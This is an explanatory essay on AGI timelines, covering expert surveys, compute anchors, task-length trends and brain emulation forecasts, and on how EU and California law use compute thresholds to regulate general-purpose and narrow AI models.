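According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace has led the research group's survey of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Some respondents estimate when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimate the same for every occupation. The table gives the year by which the combined answers reach a 50% chance of each.

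| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures up to 2023. The 2024 figures come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts published the 2024 figures in September 2026 but collected them in December 2024, the month OpenAI's o3 first did well on ARC-AGI-1, so the newest large survey records opinions that are almost two years old. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew on.

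A machine that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. Yet the forecast dates for all tasks and all occupations are 56 years apart in the latest survey, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. One possible cause is that people asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then think of a job that machines would be among the last to take over. The form of the question also affects the forecast, even when the definition stays the same. In 2023, the 50% point for all tasks was 17 years away for respondents who named a year for a given probability, and 34 years away for those who gave a probability for a given year.

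The researchers surveyed in 2023 also expected a long series of separate achievements before machines could do everything. They gave 33 of 39 specific tasks, including folding laundry and coding a payment website, at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

Forecasting platforms give earlier dates for easier targets. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has separate questions about "weakly general" AI and the first general AI system. To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a conversation test, do well on a school mathematics exam and a test of common sense, and learn an old video game. The other question requires a harder conversation test, wide exam knowledge, programming skill and the ability to assemble a model car. In late July 2026 the forecasts were August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the general system, so the harder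 requirements added about four years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that such estimates had fallen from about 50 years away to about five, even where the target includes robotics.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks its regular expert panel about a more demanding target, AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In spring 2026 the median expert gave 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record in forecasting contests, gave 2047. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the panel gave a median probability of 80%. Without that condition, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly half of 80%, or 40%, so the experts' overall median would be later than 2050.

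Researchers still disagreed widely about AGI in a small poll from October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers. About 22% thought AGI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years, but 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% must have both given an early date and said a breakthrough was needed, so some researchers seem to expect the breakthrough within a few years.

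### Counting narrow successes

Robin Hanson, the economist who thinks people could copy a brain without understanding it, has tried to forecast AGI from progress in separate AI subfields. From about 2012, he informally asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. Around a dozen answered, typically saying 5% to 10% of the way, and most had noticed no acceleration.

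Hanson reasoned that if 20 years of work covers 5% to 10% of the distance to human-level AI, ordinary AI research might need two to four centuries to cover the whole distance at that rate. He expected brain emulation to arrive well before that.

Hanson's method assumes that subfields advance separately and that general AI arrives when the slow ones have caught up. Researchers are well placed to answer its question because they know their own field better than the future of AI. But the method can't account for a technique that advances many subfields at once, as language models did for translation, summarising, question answering and programming. Within about ten years of Hanson's first interviews, machines had covered far more than another 5% of the distance to human-level ability in each of these. His forecast could still prove right for the slowest fields, such as handling unfamiliar objects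 with a robot hand, but it poorly predicted how soon broad systems would appear.

The estimate also depends heavily on whether progress is accelerating. Suppose a field has covered 7.5% of the distance in 20 years. At a constant rate, the rest will take about 247 years. If the rate has been doubling every five years and keeps doing so, the rest will take about 18 years. Most of Hanson's respondents thought they had seen no acceleration, but acceleration is easy to miss while total progress is still small.

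Grace and colleagues used a larger version of the same method in 2023. They asked respondents what fraction of the way to human level their area had come since they started working in it, and extended each answer in a straight line. The median result was 19 years. Of those respondents, 60% thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and 17% in the first half. The two surveys used different samples and came 11 years apart, so the change from centuries to 19 years may reflect differences in who answered as well as progress in AI.

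### The brain as a measure of computing power

Forecasters can use the brain to estimate how much computation intelligence requires, even without knowing how the brain works. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI capable of transforming the economy, then estimated when someone could afford it.

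The simplest anchor is a human lifetime. If the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second, it does about 10^24 in its first 10^9 seconds, or 32 years. The highest anchor is evolution, meaning all the computation done by the nervous systems of our ancestors and their contemporaries, which Cotra put at about 10^41 operations. She gave most weight to estimates between these extremes, based on how much training a neural network of roughly the brain's size would need. She combined them with forecasts of hardware prices, budgets and improvements in algorithms. Her median date was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

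Under this method, narrow systems don't have to come first, because a general system becomes possible once training it is affordable, whatever neuroscientists have discovered by then. The method works only if existing ways of training neural networks, or modest improvements on them, are enough to produce general AI. If general AI also needs a way of storing memories that nobody has discovered yet, computing power could become cheap enough years before anyone knew how to build the system.

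The highest anchor is 10^17 times the lowest, a gap of about 56 doublings. If the computation in the largest training runs doubled every six months, closing the gap would take 28 years. If it doubled every two years, closing the gap would take 113. The lifetime anchor already looks too low for language models. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, or 20 times a human lifetime's worth, and GPT-4 could not do everything a 32-year-old can. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that brains and computers use computation so differently that forecasters can learn very little about one from the other. Cotra's wide range partly allows for this, but the right number could still lie outside it.

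Bostrom's 1998 forecast, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used the brain both as a measure of computing power and as a source of methods, and the two parts of the forecast turned out very differently. To estimate the brain's computing power, Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17 operations a second, which he rounded to 10^17. Hans Moravec got a lower figure, 10^14, by comparing the retina with edge-detection programs. Bostrom calculated that the fastest supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10^14 in 2005, and the Summit supercomputer passed 10^17 in 2018.

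Bostrom was much less accurate about software. He thought neuroscientists might know enough about the cortex to simulate it efficiently by 2004 to 2008, and that they were close to finding the brain's learning rules, of which there might be only two or three. He also thought that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well. AlexNet and every large language model since have been trained with backpropagation. His overall forecast, superhuman AI in the first third of the century, could still come true by about 2033. If it does, the hardware will have arrived roughly as he expected, but the method will be one he considered unpromising.

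### The length of tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It has skilled people do a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For example, if h is 60 minutes and b is 0.86, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 12-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a five-hour one.

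METR estimates that the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 214 minutes for GPT-5 in 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's figures from January 2026 give a doubling time of about three months since 2024, and several later estimates give about four.

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when a model will have a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Getting there from 12 hours takes 3.8 doublings. A model would reach it in about May 2027 if each doubling takes four months, or in about May 2028 if each takes seven. This narrow range is one attraction of the method, but it covers only uncertainty about speed, not the possibility that the trend will bend or that the tasks are unlike real work.

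The horizon also measures a system's level of ability rather than its breadth. A program that could only write software might have a horizon of a year. When METR compared domains in July 2025, it found horizons of one to a few hours in mathematics, science questions and programming. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, though growing at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving system was improving much more slowly. A single horizon for "AI" hides this variation, and a general system would also need long horizons in the domains that lag.

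By 2026 METR's test was almost too easy to measure the best models. METR could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it considers measurements above that length unreliable. The test has few tasks that long, partly because it is expensive to pay experts to spend days on each one. Forecasters now need harder tasks to extend the trend with new measurements.

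Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, looked at breadth more directly. They asked whether AI suddenly masters small groups of tasks ("crashing waves") or improves steadily at many tasks together ("rising tides"). They collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations, and found mostly rising tides. For tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from about 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they expect AI to do most such tasks to a minimally acceptable standard by 2030, with a success rate of 88% to 97%.

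Forecasters who wait for a series of narrow breakthroughs could therefore miss most of the progress in office work. But Mertens and colleagues included only tasks that a language model could attempt in text, so their study doesn't show whether robots or brain-inspired learners would improve in the same way.

The success rates are also much higher than METR's horizons would suggest, since the best models of mid-2024 had horizons of less than half an hour. METR's tasks are mainly in software, and a program usually checks the answers, while Mertens and colleagues asked workers whether the result was good enough. Forecasts based on the two measures could differ by years even if they assumed the same rate of improvement.

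Some forecasters use task length to predict when AI will take over AI research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI so quickly that each advance speeds up the next. Such a forecast depends less on the breadth of AI's abilities than most AI forecasts do, because a system that was good only at AI research could start the explosion and then help build a general system.

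### What experts expected from brain research

Twenty years ago, many researchers expected the brain to play a larger part in general AI than it has so far. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports answers collected at a 2006 conference for the field's 50th anniversary. Of those who answered, 28% thought people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought within 25 years, or by 2031. Only 7% thought machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence by then. The questions drew different numbers of answers, but the participants seem to have expected an understanding of the brain to come before machines that matched it. Machines can now do a broad range of tasks, although no one yet understands the brain well enough to simulate human thought.

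In January 2011 Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held a conference whose programme included a talk by DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis on combining neuroscience and machine learning to build AGI. For *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants what the first human-level machine would be like. Of the 32 who answered, 8 expected something extremely close to biology, such as a whole brain emulation, 12 expected a machine substantially inspired by biology, and 12 expected a completely artificial one. So 20 expected the brain to supply much of the design, but Sandberg and Bostrom warned that the group was small and self-selected, and that the answers were statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

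They also asked participants for a milestone after which human-level AI would follow within five years. Many named animals, such as an emulated mouse, dog or monkey. Others suggested winning a formal debate, passing the Turing test, matching the best human mathematicians, or agreement that researchers understood the brain's core algorithms. By late 2026 nobody had emulated a mouse, while language models had passed at least one version of the Turing test. Anyone watching only the animal milestones would have seen almost no progress towards general AI.

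In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom put a broader question to 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied. They asked which approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person, and respondents could choose several.

| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
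| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |

Developers built language models mainly from neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, but each was chosen by fewer than 40% of respondents. The results don't show how many chose all three. AlexNet won its competition in 2012, shortly before most of the groups answered, so evidence for the combination was already available, but its importance was not yet obvious. None of the most-cited AI researchers chose emulation, compared with 46% of those who had attended a conference on AGI. So far, the most-cited researchers look more accurate on this point, although emulation could still contribute later.

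Predicted dates for brain emulation have a poor record. In 2009 Henry Markram, who led a Swiss project to simulate the brain in detail, said that a human brain could be built in ten years. Current estimates are much more cautious. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), thinks researchers could have an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or larval fish, in three to eight years. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse brain in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s. He allows that the mouse could take ten years longer than this and the human 20 to 50 years longer. He also expects the first human emulation to be a generic brain assembled from many people's data, without any particular person's memories.

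Mapping costs have fallen fast enough to make these dates more plausible. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a complete map of a mouse brain would take up to 17 years, and that paying people to check the tracing of its neurons would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks a map could be made in about five years for $100 million, largely because software can do most of the checking. But a map is only part of an emulation, and he doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much as it speeds up tracing, since tissue still has to go through slow chemical and physical steps.

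Whether these forecasts put general AI before a human brain emulation depends on how AGI is defined. Metaculus's date for the first general system is about 15 years earlier than Schons's date for a human emulation. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's stricter definition, the experts' date of 2050 or later is slightly after Schons's, though he calls his date optimistic. None of these forecasts gives a date for partial brain research that might supply a better learning rule or memory system, and the surveys no longer include a comparable question about it.

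### When a narrow success is evidence of generality

A new success should change a forecast only to the extent that it was more likely if general AI was close than if it was not. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

new odds = old odds × P(E | H) ÷ P(E | not H)

Suppose someone gives a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, to the hypothesis that a certain brain-inspired learning rule will produce a general system within ten years. A company then uses the rule in a machine that sorts parcels very well. If the machine had a 90% chance of working under the hypothesis and an 80% chance otherwise, its success multiplies the odds by only 1.125, which raises the probability from 10% to about 11%.

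Now suppose the same program, with no redesign, learns to sort parcels, understand speech and plan journeys. The forecaster thinks this had a 60% chance if the hypothesis was true and a 5% chance if it was false. The odds rise by a factor of 12, which takes the probability from 10% to about 57%. If the program had failed, the probability would have fallen to about 4%. The parcel sorter was a poor test because it would probably have worked whether or not the hypothesis was true.

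Adding up many weak successes can also mislead, because they count as separate evidence only when they test different things. Treating ten parcel sorters as ten independent pieces of evidence, a statistical version of the first-step fallacy, would raise the probability from 10% to about 27%. But if one worked, the others were likely to work too, so the last nine should hardly change the forecast.

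People can't learn much from a success they already expected. A month before Watson played *Jeopardy*, Sandberg and Bostrom asked the Oxford participants for its chance of winning, and the median answer was 64.5%. Someone who agreed with that estimate and gave general AI a 10% chance of arriving soon could not consistently have raised that chance above 15.5% (10% ÷ 0.645) when Watson won. Reaching 15.5% would require being certain that Watson would win if general AI was close.

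Some forecasters have stated such updates in advance. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study about whether AI progress would soon speed up enough to fit six years of advances into two. AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. Estimates rose to 18% in scenarios where AI systems outperformed people on month-long research projects. This must refer to the superforecasters, since the experts started above 18%. The superforecasters' odds rose by a factor of about 2.5, so they treated the milestone as real but far from conclusive evidence.

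Two forecasters can agree about an experiment and still disagree about how much to revise their dates for AGI, because they have different views about the order in which systems will arrive. A working model of the hippocampus, used on its own, is weak evidence about AGI to someone who expects brain functions to yield separate machines. But if the same model worked inside a language model, it could be strong evidence to someone who thinks memory is the only important gap in language models.

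### Milestones worth watching

In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a method for choosing milestones that give early warning, which they call canaries after the birds miners used to detect gas. Experts list the abilities an advanced system would need and draw arrows from each ability to the others it would make easier. An ability with many outgoing arrows is a good canary, because progress on it could lead to progress on several others.

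Their examples of warning signs for human-level machine intelligence included flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge, recognise when it applies and reuse it. A system with a better memory could learn from a changing environment, which would help it build models of cause and effect and plan further ahead. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, which suggests that this warning sign had not appeared by 2025.

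The method's advantage over counting successes is that experts have to explain why a milestone matters before anyone reaches it. Its weaknesses are that the arrows are guesses and that a milestone is of little use as a warning if nobody can tell whether it has been reached. Another example was symbol-like representations, internal concepts that a system can combine as people combine words. Language models acquired many of the abilities these were supposed to unlock, but researchers still disagree about whether the models have such representations.

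*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that planners use simpler triggers. They should reconsider any assumption that AGI is far away if AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research. The review also warns that yearly assessments would be too slow if change comes in the late 2020s. These triggers would detect general AI that grows out of language models, but they might miss a brain-like learner of the kind Byrnes expects, which could look unimpressive until shortly before it became general.

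A better set of milestones would include observations that the different accounts predict differently:

| Account of the order | Observations that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Brain research yields separate narrow machines for decades | Useful products each copy one brain function, and engineers have to redesign them for every new kind of task |
| One learning rule leads quickly to a general system | One unmodified program learns sight, speech and planning, and a single change to its learning rule improves all three |
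| A component from the brain completes a broad system | A memory mechanism based on the hippocampus lets a language model improve over months in a job, and the improvement disappears when researchers remove the mechanism |
| Broad systems become general without more help from the brain | Language models improve over months in a job after ordinary engineering changes, and brain-inspired replacements do no better |

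Forecasters would learn most from these observations if they first wrote down how likely each one was under each account. Otherwise, almost any result can seem to fit the account they already preferred. An accurate fly emulation, which Schons estimates will arrive between about 2029 and 2034, could provide an early test. If it led to better drones but no learning method that worked elsewhere, that would favour the account of separate machines. If the fly's way of learning also improved language models, that would strengthen the case for a component that completes a broad system.

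## What the order of arrival implies for governance

If narrow AI systems come first, governments seem to have time to prepare for general ones. They can regulate narrow systems according to their use, learn from mistakes, and have experienced inspectors in place before a general system exists.

This conclusion depends on more than narrow systems arriving first. The gap between the first useful narrow systems and the first general one has to be longer than governments take to make rules. Lessons from regulating a parcel sorter have to help regulators with a machine that can also write contracts and run a laboratory. The general system also has to come from the research that regulators are watching. Language models became broad with little help from neuroscience, so a regulator who had watched only brain-inspired robots would have had no warning of them.

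The European Union's experience suggests that extra time is easy to waste. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 sorted AI systems by intended use and had no category for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared while lawmakers were still negotiating, and the law they adopted in 2024 had a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

That chapter has applied since August 2025. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the main rules for specialised uses come later. Rules for areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing start in December 2027, and rules for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts start in August 2028. Lawmakers postponed them because technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready. Europe regulated general systems sooner even though it had had plenty of time to learn about narrow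 ones, since banks had used credit-scoring software for decades.

A short gap would be much harder to use. More than six and a half years will have passed between the Commission's proposal and the date the first of the postponed rules takes effect. *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that a brain-like system could go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in at most two years. At the same pace as the EU, a government that proposed a law at the start of those two years would be less than a third of the way to putting it into effect by the end.

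### Where European law draws the line

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many products. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research before putting them on the market. Like DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", it doesn't include a list of tasks or a test.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that a precise list of abilities isn't feasible, so they use the amount of computation in training instead. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

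Developers can estimate the number of operations fairly easily. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A model with a billion weights that trains on 17 trillion tokens needs about 10^23 operations. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission set the threshold at 10^22 operations in an earlier draft. Officials raised it because the smaller models they had used as examples came from universities and research non-profits, which they did not mean to cover.

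The Commission calls computation "an imperfect proxy" for generality. A model above the threshold is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model below it is general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks. The guidelines give several examples of specialised models that fall outside the rules even though their training took 10^24 operations. A model that only transcribes speech meets the criterion because it generates text, but the Commission excludes it because it does one kind of task. A chess program or a weather model doesn't meet the criterion, because it doesn't generate language or turn text into pictures.

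The emphasis on language reflects the Commission's view that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. This view fits the AI of 2025 well but brain-inspired research less well, since a robot that could learn almost anything a dog can learn would produce no language. The exception for unexpectedly broad models could still cover such a robot, but only after someone had judged how broad its abilities were.

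Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities could do large-scale damage to public health, security or society. The law presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. Providers of models with systemic risk have to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A provider can contest the presumption, but has to supply evidence that its model is less capable than presumed.

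The EU therefore has one approach for specialised systems and another for the most powerful general models. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a systemic-risk model to a jet engine that could go into many kinds of aircraft. Inspectors can judge the aircraft by its purpose, but they have to judge the engine by its power because they don't yet know where people will put it.

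The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Later that month, its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, in two sets, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

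By November, the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The same newsletter describes an open letter that points out a weakness in the system: the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about their own models. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computation and test results itself.

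### One transcription model under two laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, starts from a similar idea but uses different criteria. It covers "foundation models", which it defines as models trained on a broad dataset, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A foundation model becomes a "frontier model" if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. Developers of frontier models have to report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

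The speech-transcription model in the Commission's guidelines was trained with 10^24 operations. That is above the EU's threshold for general-purpose models, but the Commission excludes the model because it is too narrow. California's threshold is 100 times higher than the amount used to train it.

Suppose the developer now trains a much larger version with 2 × 10^26 operations, and it still only transcribes. This is far above the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, but that presumption applies only to general-purpose models, so the transcriber remains outside the rules. It is also above California's threshold, but it isn't a foundation model because nobody designed it for generality. Both laws apply their computation thresholds only to general models, so more computation alone doesn't bring a narrow model under either law.

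| Model | Training operations | General-purpose in the EU | Presumed systemic risk in the EU | Frontier model in California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech transcriber | 10^24 | No | No | No |
| Much larger speech transcriber | 2 × 10^26 | No | No | No |
| A language model like GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No |
| A language model like GPT-4 | About 2 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A larger language model | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

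EU and California law could classify a transcription model differently if it became broad by accident. Suppose that after training on enough speech it could also summarise meetings, answer spoken questions and explain a legal argument. The EU's definition concerns what a model can do, so the model would probably count as general-purpose. California's definition also concerns what the developer designed the model to do, and the developer could argue that it designed this one only to transcribe. GPT-2 learned to attempt summaries without being trained to summarise, so unplanned abilities are a realistic problem for a definition that depends on design.

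### Specialised models that could do great harm

Exempting narrow systems makes sense only if they are less dangerous than general ones, and some are not. In 2022 a small American drug-discovery company reported that it had reversed the goal of a program that could only design molecules and normally steered away from poisonous ones. In less than six hours on an ordinary in-house server, the program generated 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX.

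Biological design models raise similar worries. They learn from sequences of DNA or protein much as language models learn from text, and can then propose new ones. In 2025 researchers in California used a family of these models, Evo, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built several hundred of these genomes in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses can't infect people and might help treat bacterial infections. The developers had also kept viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the models' original training data. But the experiment showed that a model with no general intelligence can help design a working virus.

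President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, it set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23. ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, which is roughly ten times the biological threshold but a hundredth of the general one.

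President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the biological threshold. Neither California's SB 53 nor the Commission's guidelines contain a similar one. ESM3 produces proteins, not language, so it doesn't meet the EU's criterion for a general-purpose model, and it is far too small to fall under SB 53. SB 53 counts help with biological weapons as a catastrophic risk, but only when the help comes from a frontier model. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses also omits biological design.

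American policy has moved towards regulating a later step, the ordering of DNA. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. This approach regulates by use, which the narrow-first argument supports, and it works regardless of which software designed the sequence.

Screening has gaps, however. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft reported that AI tools could rewrite the sequences of dangerous proteins so that screening software missed many of them. The suppliers improved their software, which then caught about 97% of the versions most likely to still work. The researchers ran the experiment entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the missed sequences would have been harmful.

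A regulator can't judge how dangerous a system is by its breadth alone. A broad system's uses are hard to predict, but a narrow system can be obviously dangerous. The AI Act partly reflects this. Its largest fines, up to 7% of worldwide turnover, are for banned uses such as social scoring and the untargeted collection of facial images, both of which a fairly simple system can do.

### A general learner that needs little computation

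Computation is a useful warning sign because the general systems built so far have needed so much of it, but a brain-like learner might need much less. Byrnes thinks that a single gaming graphics card could train one, perhaps within a couple of weeks. If the card does 10^14 operations a second, two weeks of training comes to about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. That is about 800,000 times below California's threshold and 800 times below the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model, 10^23 operations, which the card would take 32 years to reach.

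The problem remains under a less extreme estimate. Cotra's lowest anchor, the computation a brain does in about 32 years, is 10^24 operations. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person would exceed the EU's compute threshold for general-purpose models if it produced language. But it would reach only a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a hundredth of California's threshold.

European law could still cover such a machine. The Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, however little computation the model used. But under the 2025 guidelines, a provider must notify the Commission only if the model's training computation passes a threshold, so somebody else would have to notice a model below it. If Byrnes is right that brain-like systems will look unimpressive until shortly before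 they become general, few people would be looking. A laboratory might also keep its early versions off the market, and the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research.

California's law has no way to designate a smaller model, but it requires a state department to review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes. These reviews might help if computation gradually became a poor guide.

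Lowering the thresholds far enough would not work either. A limit of 10^20 operations would cover anyone who ran a good graphics card for two weeks, including students and hobbyists. Governments would have to test what systems can do or restrict the research itself, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

The thresholds will also become less reliable even without a breakthrough in neuroscience. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation language models need to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^25 operations today would take 10^24 after a little over two years. The Commission can change its thresholds to keep up with steady progress like this, but not to account for a sudden discovery it hasn't heard about.

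For now, compute thresholds are a reasonable way to find the most powerful models, since GPT-4's training took about 200,000 times as much computation as two weeks on Byrnes's graphics card. Nobody can check his estimate until someone builds the learner. A government that thought he had even a 5% chance of being right might still want inspectors who understood brain-inspired research, because they couldn't assess it by counting operations.

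### Proposals to keep AI specialised

Some people think governments should keep AI narrow on purpose. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that the main danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality (breadth) and intelligence (level). A system with only one or two of these is easier to control. AlphaFold, for example, is superhuman at its one task but pursues no goals of its own.

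Aguirre proposes rules that become stricter as a system combines more of the three properties. Developers of systems with all three would need approval in advance and would be legally responsible for any harm, even if they had been careful. He would also ban systems that used more than 10^27 operations in training or 10^20 operations a second when running, at least until governments had agreed on how to make them safe. He expects specialised tools to provide most of what people hope to get from AI, including new medicines and scientific discoveries.

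The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, published a stricter draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and have inspectors monitor those above 10^22. An international body could exempt activities it considered safe, with self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient AI methods. This restriction could cover a learning rule copied from the brain, which a limit on computation would not.

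Commercial pressure makes any such policy hard to maintain. One broad model can replace many of the specialised systems that Drexler expected, and a company can sell it to customers whose needs it did not anticipate. Aguirre's liability rules are meant to weaken this incentive by making general, autonomous systems more expensive to sell. They might work within one country, but they would also give companies a reason to develop such systems elsewhere.

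Training a model on text gives it broad abilities, whether or not anyone wants them. A developer can sell the model as a letter-writing tool, but anyone who gets hold of the weights can probably recover its other abilities.

Removing knowledge before training works better. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit, and the UK's AI Security Institute filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of a language model's training text. The resulting model resisted extensive attempts to teach it the missing material afterwards, and its other abilities didn't suffer. However, it could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. The filter removed one subject but didn't make the model narrow, because it could still read and reason about new material.

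Users can also combine narrow tools into a broader system. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems address part of this problem. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that officials would treat connected systems as one if their combined purpose or output affects a decision about a person, and would apply the same rule to agents that coordinate a series of actions. A company couldn't avoid the rules on recruitment by splitting its software into one program that reads applications and another that ranks them.

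The draft applies only where the combined system has a high-risk purpose, and a general assistant may have no particular purpose. The rules for general-purpose AI don't entirely fill this gap, because they apply to individual models, not to collections of them. A hundred specialised models coordinated by a small program could do a wide range of work even if none of them were general-purpose. Today the coordinator is usually a large language model, which the law covers, so the gap is mostly theoretical. It would matter more if someone built a good coordinator using little computation.

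These objections are strongest for systems trained on text. Weather models and protein predictors stay specialised without legal pressure because their data describe one subject. A copy of the fly's motion detector would stay narrow too, but a buyer could retrain a parcel sorter for other tasks if it used a general learning rule from the cortex. Regulators who exempt specialised products would therefore need to consider how easily someone could broaden a system, as well as what it does when it is sold.

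### Whether to fund research on copying the brain

Governments and donors can also affect the order of arrival through the research they fund. People who worry about AI risk have changed their minds about whole brain emulation more than once. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon reports that the vast majority of participants in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop thought emulation would be a safer way to reach AGI. One of her reasons was that psychologists already know a good deal about people, so a project could choose whom to emulate with some care. Another was that emulated people could run fast and in many copies, which would help them supervise less human kinds of AI.

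The workshop linked to the 2011 Singularity Summit advised against speeding up emulation technology, partly because neuromorphic AI might arrive before emulation. The other arguments didn't settle the question, so the organisers used timing as a tiebreaker. They reasoned that emulation research would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to learn how to make it safe. They presented this as their best guess and admitted that their way of collecting opinions had many shortcomings. One reader pointed out that the same reasoning counts against speeding up ordinary AI, and the organisers agreed.

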